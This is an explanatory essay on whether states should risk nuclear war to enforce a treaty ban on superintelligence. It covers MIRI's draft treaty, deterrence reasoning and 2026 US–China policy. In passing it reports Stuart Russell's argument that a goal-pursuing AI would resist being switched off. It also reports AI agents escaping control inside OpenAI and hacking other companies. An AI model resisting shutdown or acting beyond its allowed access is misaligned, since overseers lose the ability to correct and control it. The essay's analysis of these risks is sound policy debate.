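# Whether to risk nuclear war to enforce a ban on advanced AI

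## The proposal and what is in dispute

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone want states to ban its development by treaty. As a last resort, they would have the treaty's members destroy the data centres of a state that defies the ban, even if that state has nuclear weapons. Critics say such an attack could kill billions of people, would probably fail, or would be wrong even if its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms.

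In one hypothetical case, most governments have agreed to stop training AI above a certain level of ability. One nuclear-armed state has stayed out and is building a data centre that will draw as much electricity as a small city. Intelligence services in the member states believe that the AI trained there could outstrip human beings at almost everything and escape anyone's control. Talks and sanctions have failed. The members can either bomb the site with conventional weapons and risk nuclear retaliation, or leave it standing and risk an AI that no one can control. They can only guess roughly how likely each disaster is, and they have perhaps a few months to decide.

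### Superintelligence, and why one state can undo a ban

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though the leading AI companies are trying to. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it would pursue its own objectives, whereas people decide whether to use a bomb. Miotti adds that its makers could not be sure what those objectives were, because engineers train such systems on enormous quantities of data rather than writing them line by line.

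Common Dreams (2026) relays an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why that would be deadly. He argues that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. If the system is also much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they may be unable to switch it off.

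People disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at over 10 percent. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) cites that figure and complains that nobody has explained how a language model would do it. Readers who agree with Biddle will find it hard to take the case for bombing seriously, so the argument over force is mostly among people who already think the danger is large.

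In this debate, a "moratorium", "pause" or "halt" means a ban on developing AI beyond a set level until agreed safety conditions are met. The ban need not affect AI that people already use, such as chatbots or tools for finding new medicines.

Members of a moratorium would have to be able to notice a breach, and the way companies build AI makes this easier. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and few firms can supply those chips. According to Miotti, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print them, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of them. The data centres that house the chips are too big to hide from satellites. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United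 Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

Data centres are also easy to target because they are large and stay in one place. But a photograph of the roof can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so a government considering a strike would also need inspectors, spies or intercepted messages. Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed to train such a model, possibly within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible. If so, bombing large sites would stop working at about the same time, because training would no longer require them.

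Unlike a fishing treaty, a moratorium on superintelligence may do no good if even one country ignores it, because a system that escaped control there could harm people in every country. The moratorium would also put its members at a disadvantage, since they would give up the commercial and military gains of better AI while a holdout state, meaning one that refuses to join or later leaves, kept collecting them. Two heads of AI companies apply the same reasoning to their own companies. According to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours trying to slow down on a similar condition.

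The speed of AI progress makes a holdout even more worrying. According to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems in Anthropic's own laboratory had been doing more and more to develop the next generation of AI since about that summer. If each generation builds a better one faster, a state that started some way behind might catch up before negotiations with it had finished. A holdout would be a threat only if it had the chips, power and engineers to build advanced AI. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

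### Strikes, threats and the ways a nuclear war could start

People often describe the proposal as a plan to fight a nuclear war over AI, which runs together acts that carry very different risks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of enforcement, wrote in TIME magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of nuclear war in doing so. He was describing a conventional strike, meaning an attack with non-nuclear weapons. Such a strike might target data centres, chip factories or their power supply.

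The nuclear danger in a conventional strike comes from the holdout's response. That response could lead to nuclear escalation, in which a smaller conflict grows into the use of nuclear weapons, even if nobody wanted a nuclear war at the start. For example, the holdout might fire missiles at the airfields the bombers came from. The attackers might then destroy its radars to protect their next wave of aircraft. The holdout's commanders, no longer able to see what is coming, might fear losing their nuclear weapons and use some of them first.

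Threatening a strike differs from carrying one out, because no strike takes place if the threat works. Suppose a holdout defies the threat one time in five, the members then carry it out half the time, and a strike leads to nuclear war one time in ten. A strike then carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, while the policy of threatening one carries a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and the rough calculation leaves out some real dangers, such as the holdout putting its missiles on alert in response to the threat. Still, a person could accept the 1 percent risk and reject the 10 percent risk. But a threat deters only if the holdout believes it, and a government that would never accept the larger risk may struggle to convince the holdout.

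Lawyers and strategists also distinguish two kinds of attack by their timing. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that is about to happen, for example by bombing aircraft that are already fuelled and armed for a raid. A preventive attack is meant to remove a danger expected later, for example by bombing the factory that will make the aircraft. Bombing a half-built data centre is therefore preventive. But the old definitions were not made for what the members fear, which is a machine that nobody controls. The danger in the last week of a dangerous training run is arguably as imminent as a raid, yet the holdout's government may not be planning to attack anyone.

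AI could bring about a nuclear war through enforcement of a ban or, without a ban, through states continuing to race and putting AI to military use. Biddle, drawing on a CNN report of September 2026, describes an incident from that spring in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officers believed it, and American forces hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident did not involve superintelligence. A race could also tempt a state that thought it was losing to attack the leader before the lead became permanent.

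A world without airstrikes on data centres still has some risk of nuclear war, so the argument against enforcement rests on the risk it adds, minus any it removes by ending the AI race. One incident with one ship is far too little evidence to estimate either amount.

### Four positions

Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, want a treaty that its members would enforce by military means as a last resort, and MIRI has published a draft. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states discourage one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Common Dreams notes that this sabotage could extend to attacks on data centres. Others want a ban enforced through inspections, trade controls and diplomacy, without military threats.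 Still others oppose a ban because they expect great benefits from AI or think that a country that stops will lose to one that does not.

Not every position fits neatly into one of these camps. Miotti, for instance, wants governments to deter any outsider from building superintelligence, and names export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as the means. He does not discuss what should happen if these measures fail to stop a determined nuclear power, which is the case on which supporters and opponents of force disagree.

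### Policy in December 2026

No moratorium exists. The closest proposal in American politics is a bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

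The sponsors' definition is wider than the usual one. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary sets it lower. The summary covers AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban with this definition would apply well before AI greatly surpassed people.

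Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. They do not list military action among these means. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would have the new department work with the State Department on the agreements. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an international agreement.

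The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, which improves its chances of a vote. President Donald Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

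Trump's own approach relies on the companies. On 29 September 2026 he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their most advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this, but none of these measures limits how capable a model may become. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the commitments as voluntary and not backed by new regulatory requirements, although Trump called them morally binding.

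The accord's title can mislead because American officials now generally use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any kind. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

That holds for the talks with China too. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said China is close enough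 behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence or using force to prevent it. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced one point of agreement, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He also said that the competition for AI supremacy would go on regardless, according to The Straits Times'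 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

An agreement of that sort concerns the military path to nuclear war and does not limit what either country may build. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". If other states formed a moratorium and Trump kept to that policy, the United States would be the nuclear-armed holdout in the opening example.

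## The case for accepting some risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in March 2023 in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short, because he guessed that learning to make superintelligence safe could take 30 years or more. He also expected the first serious failure to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

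He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. He said he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the agreement.

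Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over "preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed members would run some risk of one to prevent large training runs.

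Yudkowsky soon conceded that this was extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the states that sign them, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He expected everyone to die, and was describing what it would take to avoid that.

A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing. Some of the coverage made the proposal sound more violent than it was. Futurism described his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", although he had specified the means. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that continued their research, which he had not written. But Vice also raised an objection that applies to his actual proposal. If the United States or China bombed a data centre in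 the other country, the two would be at war, and a full nuclear exchange between them would kill billions of people.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky has developed the argument since then with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They published a book together in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.
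2. It would do so wherever someone built it, so a ban has to hold in every country.
3. A nuclear war would kill a great many people but would leave survivors.
4. Sooner or later, some state will break a ban that nobody is prepared to enforce.
5. States should therefore accept some risk of nuclear war in order to enforce the ban.

*How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) calls extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with current techniques. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) gives MIRI's reasons. Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for AI to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, it took programs no more than a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Bensinger and colleagues also think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be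 the wrong ones.

An AI with the wrong goals could kill people without being hostile to them. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses a comparison with ants on a building site, where the builders have nothing against the ants but want the land. Soares expects a superintelligence to treat people in much the same way, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. He grants that people might recover from losing control of a weaker system. But he thinks nobody could stop an escaped system above some level of ability, so engineers would have to get its goals right the first time.

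Recent events give this some support. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a retrospective on the book, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, but the agents fell far short of superintelligence, so whether people could stop a much more capable system remains open. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, thinks the case still depends on questions nobody has resolved.

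Yudkowsky wants a moratorium to bind even countries that never signed it, because a single country could undo it. His April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which data centres are legal only in Iceland. He sees little value in partial success for the same reason. He argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

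The comparison with nuclear war depends on whether anyone would survive. Soares told Bateman that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and that a superintelligence transforming the planet would not. Yudkowsky went further in 2023, when someone on Twitter asked him how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks). He answered that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because people would then still have a chance of reaching the stars someday. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

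That is a very low standard, and a war that killed nine people in ten might still meet it. But he was asked about the most he would accept, and he hopes that enforcing a ban would take little actual force.

Yudkowsky argues that a ban needs force behind it because it can't be one of those treaties that governments sign without meaning to enforce. In their book, he and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Member states would have to be prepared to bomb unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, because, they write, "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty provides for the use of force.

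Yudkowsky finds the history of nuclear weapons encouraging. In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting the bomb. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to slow its spread, although they hated each other, because both expected to suffer in a nuclear war. This shows that rivals can cooperate out of fear, but the controls on nuclear weapons could survive some failures. North Korea built a bomb, and most other countries still went without one. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a moratorium could not survive even one such failure, so it would need much stricter enforcement than the nuclear rules have ever had.

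### What happens if the danger is smaller

Of the four premises, the argument depends most on the claim that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of the world's 8 billion people and, generously, that bombing a data centre would be certain to stop the AI. If the AI were otherwise certain to kill everyone, bombing would save 4 billion lives even if it were sure to start the war. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, leaving it alone would kill 800 million people on average, so bombing would save lives on average only if its risk of starting the war were below 20 percent. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, that limit falls to 2 percent.

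These numbers are made up, and they count only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a higher risk of war to prevent extinction. Still, someone can justify almost any war that leaves survivors if they are nearly sure that AI would otherwise cause extinction, but not if they think it merely possible.

Soares says that AI researchers widely accept only a weaker version of his view, in which rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. He thinks even this is ample reason to stop. He told Bateman that if a bridge had a 25 percent chance of collapsing, the city would close it and build a better one. That seems right as an argument for a moratorium, but it is a much weaker argument for bombing a country that refuses to join, because closing a bridge doesn't risk killing half the city. A person could accept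 the analogy and want a worldwide ban, but still refuse to risk nuclear war to enforce it.

The argument also assumes that force would work. If the holdout could rebuild in a year, or train its model somewhere the bombers didn't know about, the members would have risked a war for a short delay. Soares gave Bateman the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, and said it had held the programme back for a decent amount of time. Bateman replied that it had only delayed matters, since both countries later attacked Iran by conventional means. Soares agreed but said that one should start with the delaying actions anyway.

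### Why he wants the threat made openly

After the TIME article, Yudkowsky explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that the risk he meant was retaliation by the holdout. He has since called the taboo against first use one of the great triumphs of the postwar period. He sees no reason to break it, since a conventional missile can destroy a data centre.

In a podcast interview before the TIME article, Yudkowsky wondered aloud how the world might get to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to uphold a ban. When a reader brought up the remark in 2026, he said he had been speaking off the cuff, trying to picture a world that had already survived. He took it back and apologised.

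He wanted the threat stated in public because he worried about miscalculation. He explained this in 2023 with an example in which Britain, the United States and China believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia starts building a large GPU cluster.

In Yudkowsky's example, the three allies would rather bomb the cluster than let Russia finish it, even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Russia's leaders don't know this, and they expect their promise to retaliate against any attack to deter the allies. Suppose they would give up the project if they thought the chance of an airstrike was above 20 percent. They estimate it at 5 percent, but it is really 90 percent. They go ahead, the allies bomb the site, and Russia has to choose between nuclear war and breaking its word. If its leaders had known the true figure, they would never have started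 building.

A clear warning given early enough would correct the mistake while Russia could still easily change course. Yudkowsky pointed out that the warning would be worth giving even if the allies were wrong about AI and the cluster was harmless, because the allies will act on what they believe and Russia needs to know what they will do.

In TIME he asked governments to run "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, but in this example he is prepared for the allies to attack even though retaliation is certain. Only someone almost sure that the cluster would kill everyone could defend such an attack.

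Yudkowsky uses two historical examples to argue for openness. He writes that, on one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic messages himself, without professional diplomats to interpret them, and took them as a sign that Britain would give way. Yudkowsky thinks a similar misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990. The Polish example supports his argument less well than he suggests. Britain had publicly promised to defend Poland months before the invasion, but Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, persuaded him that the British were bluffing, and had the German embassy in London send translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. Plainer language might not have helped, because Hitler didn't believe the threat.

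A government that wants the AI badly enough will also look for reasons to disbelieve a threat, and it can make a threat of its own. Once Russia has publicly vowed to retaliate and the allies have publicly vowed to strike, each side knows what the other has promised, and neither can back down without humiliation. Openness therefore prevents wars that start because one side misjudged the other, but it does less to prevent a war in which both sides meant their threats, and could make one more likely. Some critics call the policy nuclear blackmail.

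In 2026, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want diplomats to tell it sincerely that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for the country and its leaders probably know it. Even if they might, he wouldn't let them "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth".

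This is about the easiest case for Yudkowsky's policy. All the great powers are on one side, and the holdout has few weapons and could hardly expect to survive using them. Vice's scenario is much worse, with the United States and China bombing each other. Yudkowsky would answer that the two countries are supposed to enforce the moratorium together. That is a good answer only if both join, and Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence.

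Soares puts more weight on what should happen before any bombing. Bateman asked him what to do if the rogue state were North Korea, India or Pakistan, and he said that with proper diplomacy it should never come to war. He would rely first on every state seeing that superintelligence was against its own interests, then on monitoring and the treaty's penalties, and then on non-violent sabotage. If all that failed, he thought states should be willing to defend their lives, and should say so beforehand. He was a little less definite than the TIME article about which danger is worse, saying that states should rank superintelligence above nuclear war, "or at least on par" with it.

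Bateman suggested that the members would also have to convince North Korea that they wanted only to stop the AI, not overthrow the government, and Soares agreed. A government that expects to lose one building has much less reason to use its nuclear weapons than one that expects to lose power. But the same aircraft could be used for either purpose, and the government would have to judge the attackers' intentions during the bombing.

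Some people who want enforcement would rather not talk about it. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. When asked in Liron Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026) whether to get some bombs ready in case data centres went rogue, he said that he disagreed with Yudkowsky on this point and that "certain things don't have to be said". Harris and his brother Edouard think the United States should prepare its enforcement tools now. They expect it to need them after an AI disaster has killed many people and frightened Trump and Xi into making a deal.

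Some of what Yudkowsky wants would survive Harris's objection. Only the holdout's leaders have to know about the threat, and an ambassador can warn them in private. But a private threat is easier to abandon quietly, which gives the holdout more reason to doubt it. A president who has made the threat on television will suffer politically for backing down, which makes the threat more believable but also harder to withdraw if the intelligence about the data centre turns out to be wrong.

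### State force and private violence

By 2026 Yudkowsky was also answering critics who argued that anyone who really believed AI companies were about to kill everyone would feel entitled to attack them. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Others had for years quoted Yudkowsky as wanting to bomb data centres. He called that quotation a fabrication, because he had written about governments enforcing an existing ban, not about an individual bombing one data centre while all the others kept running.

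He has never denied that law depends on force. In 2023 he wrote that effective treaties may require sanctions that starve families or wars that kill people, and that those who propose treaties should admit it. He hopes the threat will work, but he added that he saw threatening such things and never having to do them as "not very morally distinct" from doing them.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that state force differs from private violence in that people can see it coming and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't shoot them for not paying. This can be true even when the law is terrible. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest but at least knows how to stay safe. If any angry citizen might attack, people don't know who might attack them or for what, so they can't learn what to avoid.

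Yudkowsky's other argument is that private violence wouldn't stop AI from improving. If someone killed a researcher who was about to make a discovery, another would make a different one a few months later. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. He thinks that even if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. Only a rule that applied to every company in every country could work, and no private attacker can impose one. Attacks would also reduce public sympathy for the movement, and he cites evidence that non-violent movements succeed more often than violent ones.

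Some readers were uneasy that he had spent so long on whether terrorism works when he could have simply said that it is wrong. One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always punish predictably. In the English Civil War, the commenter noted, Parliament used force against King Charles I because he was violating established rules, so Parliament had the better claim to be defending the law even though the Crown was the lawful government. The commenter added that states can also be capricious in choosing whom to prosecute.

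The objection is more serious between countries than within one. A citizen who thinks the police have acted unlawfully can often go to court, but a country that rejects the ban and has its data centre bombed may have no court that can hold the attackers to account. That country would also have had no part in writing the rule. Yudkowsky's test doesn't require consent, since North Korea could avoid an attack by obeying a rule it had never accepted. A shopkeeper can also predict and avoid a gang's violence by paying it off, so something more has to distinguish the moratorium's members from the gang.

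Yudkowsky says the force must be "uniform and universal". Members who bombed only forbidden sites and held their own data centres to the same limits would look much more like police than members who used the rule to cripple a rival. The hard test would be an American refusal to join, because the other members would then have to make the same threat to the United States that Yudkowsky would have them make to North Korea, and be ready to carry it out.

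## How a treaty would authorise force, and whether international law allows it

The use of force to uphold a moratorium can be predictable only if a treaty sets out who may attack, on what evidence and within what limits. MIRI has tried to write such a treaty. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its drafters warned that they were not policymakers and did not know international law well. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version with notes on precedents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In both versions, Article XII permits members to use force, termed Protective Actions.

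### What the agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer), and its inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The limit is low enough that a training run could break the ban without coming anywhere near superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, exceeded it, taking about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve.

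Members would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would take a little over two days.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines for making them to countries outside the agreement, and could take Protective Actions against those countries. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. It would still be subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

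### Article XII, step by step

Before acting, a member needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, forbidden activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be. Purpose would be especially hard to prove, because the same chips can train a superintelligence or a better chatbot. The September draft addresses this with a presumption that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Members would then have to show only that a training run exceeded the limits, which is much easier, but the presumption would also cover models no more capable than those of 2025.

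The action must also be necessary and proportionate. If cutting the power would stop the training, for example, bombing the building would be unnecessary. It is less clear what members should weigh when judging proportionality. A raid that kills ten technicians looks proportionate if they count only the damage at the site, but perhaps not if they also count a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. A note in the September draft compares the danger of one superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, which suggests that its drafters would accept a good deal of risk.

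Force is supposed to be a last resort, after members have tried trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the draft doesn't define. Since a large cluster can exceed the training limit in days, a government could describe almost any forbidden training run as time-sensitive.

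If milder measures fail, members may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or disable or destroy them by military means. Article XII does not explicitly limit the type of weapon, though Scher and colleagues have narrowly targeted airstrikes in mind. Members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use the operation to take territory, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims.

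The attacker must publish a statement that explains the purpose of the attack, identifies the targets and promises to stop once stated conditions are met. It can publish this when the attack begins, or later if security requires, so the holdout may get no specific warning. Any earlier threat would have to come from the treaty or from separate diplomacy.

An action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, or when someone verifies that the holdout's chips have been surrendered or destroyed. The attacker can also end it by declaring that the threat has passed.

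Any member may decide on its own, without a vote, that the conditions for an attack are met. Yet under the November draft, a surprise inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, so a member would need more support to inspect a suspicious building than to bomb it. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling before attacking, and they set short deadlines for disputes to make that more likely. They add that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

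The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can punish the attacker with extra monitoring, the loss of AI hardware or a call for sanctions.

### What changed between the two drafts

The grounds for using force and the permitted measures stayed the same, but the body that reviews an attack changed greatly. In September the Executive Council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and decided most matters by majority. It had to report on each Protective Action to a conference in which every member had a vote.

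The November draft cut the Council to the United States and China, with room for others later, and dropped the duty to report to all members. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the Council acts by unanimous consensus. Nothing in Article XII stops a government from voting on its own attack, so the United States could block any finding against itself. Under the September draft, the other members could have outvoted it. Two governments can decide faster than 15, but smaller countries would have to trust Washington and Beijing to judge their own and each other's attacks fairly.

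MIRI also transferred the job of certifying that the danger is over from an international agency to the coalition. It dropped the word "shall" from the limits on force as well. The September draft says members "shall minimize" collateral harm and "shall not" use an attack as a pretext for other aims, while the November draft says they "minimize" harm and that Protective Actions "are not used" as a pretext. Treaty drafters normally write "shall" to mark a binding duty. This looks like a change of style, since the November draft drops the word from many other articles too, but a government that had broken the limits could try to exploit it.

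### One case from first evidence to strike

Suppose a nuclear-armed country has never joined the agreement. It bought 2,000 H100 chips before the ban and is smuggling in 8,000 more. In January a member's satellites photograph new power lines and cooling equipment at the site, and a shipping clerk hands over delivery records.

The Executive Council asks the country what it is doing. A member would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council called for an inspection, but this country has accepted none of these duties and ignores the request. In February the members cut off trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. They ask the Security Council to act, but a permanent member vetoes the resolution.

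In April an engineer defects and reports that a training run far above 10^24 FLOP will start within a week. The members now have evidence of an imminent intention to break the limit. The United States hacks the cooling system, but the operators repair it in three days. American aircraft then destroy the building, and the White House publishes its statement the same morning. Satellite images show that the roof is gone, but not whether the operators had already moved some of the chips. The United States declares that the threat has passed, and the Executive Council begins its review.

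The other members have promised in Article XII not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to retaliate. If the site was near the Chinese border, that promise could give Chinese commanders less reason to mistake the raid for the start of a wider war.

But the country that the Americans bombed has not joined, so it can call the raid aggression and fire missiles at the airfields without violating the treaty. Article XII therefore binds governments that have already agreed to the ban but not the nuclear-armed holdout, whose response matters most. A holdout willing to promise not to retaliate would probably have been willing to join.

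### Why MIRI expects little need for force

MIRI answers that a coalition in control of the chip supply could usually stop a holdout without attacking it. Few firms design and make advanced processors, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. A holdout's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and monitoring would prevent it from secretly renting chips from the coalition. Coalition members would offer new members the use of their computing clusters for beneficial work, and would refuse to buy AI services from countries that stayed out.

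That is a strong answer for most of the world. North Korea would struggle to build the factories it needed, and a government with few chips has little to lose by joining. The answer does not work for the United States or China, and MIRI itself considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. A country with enough chips for one attempt at advanced AI is a difficult case in between. MIRI accepts that such a country might race to finish before anyone could stop it, and that members with chips might then abandon the agreement and race too.

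In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes a coalition of middle powers if the superpowers stay out of the treaty, with penalties that rise to full economic isolation. This would put pressure on the United States or China without needing permission from either. However, middle powers depend heavily on trade with both countries, so the penalties could hurt the coalition at least as much as the country it is penalising.

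MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China could likewise cooperate despite their distrust if they came to see superintelligence as an equally serious threat.

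The comparison makes cooperation more believable, but it gives less support for attacking a holdout. In both examples, the allies were fighting a country that had already invaded one of them, whereas a holdout that is training a model hasn't invaded anyone. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is.
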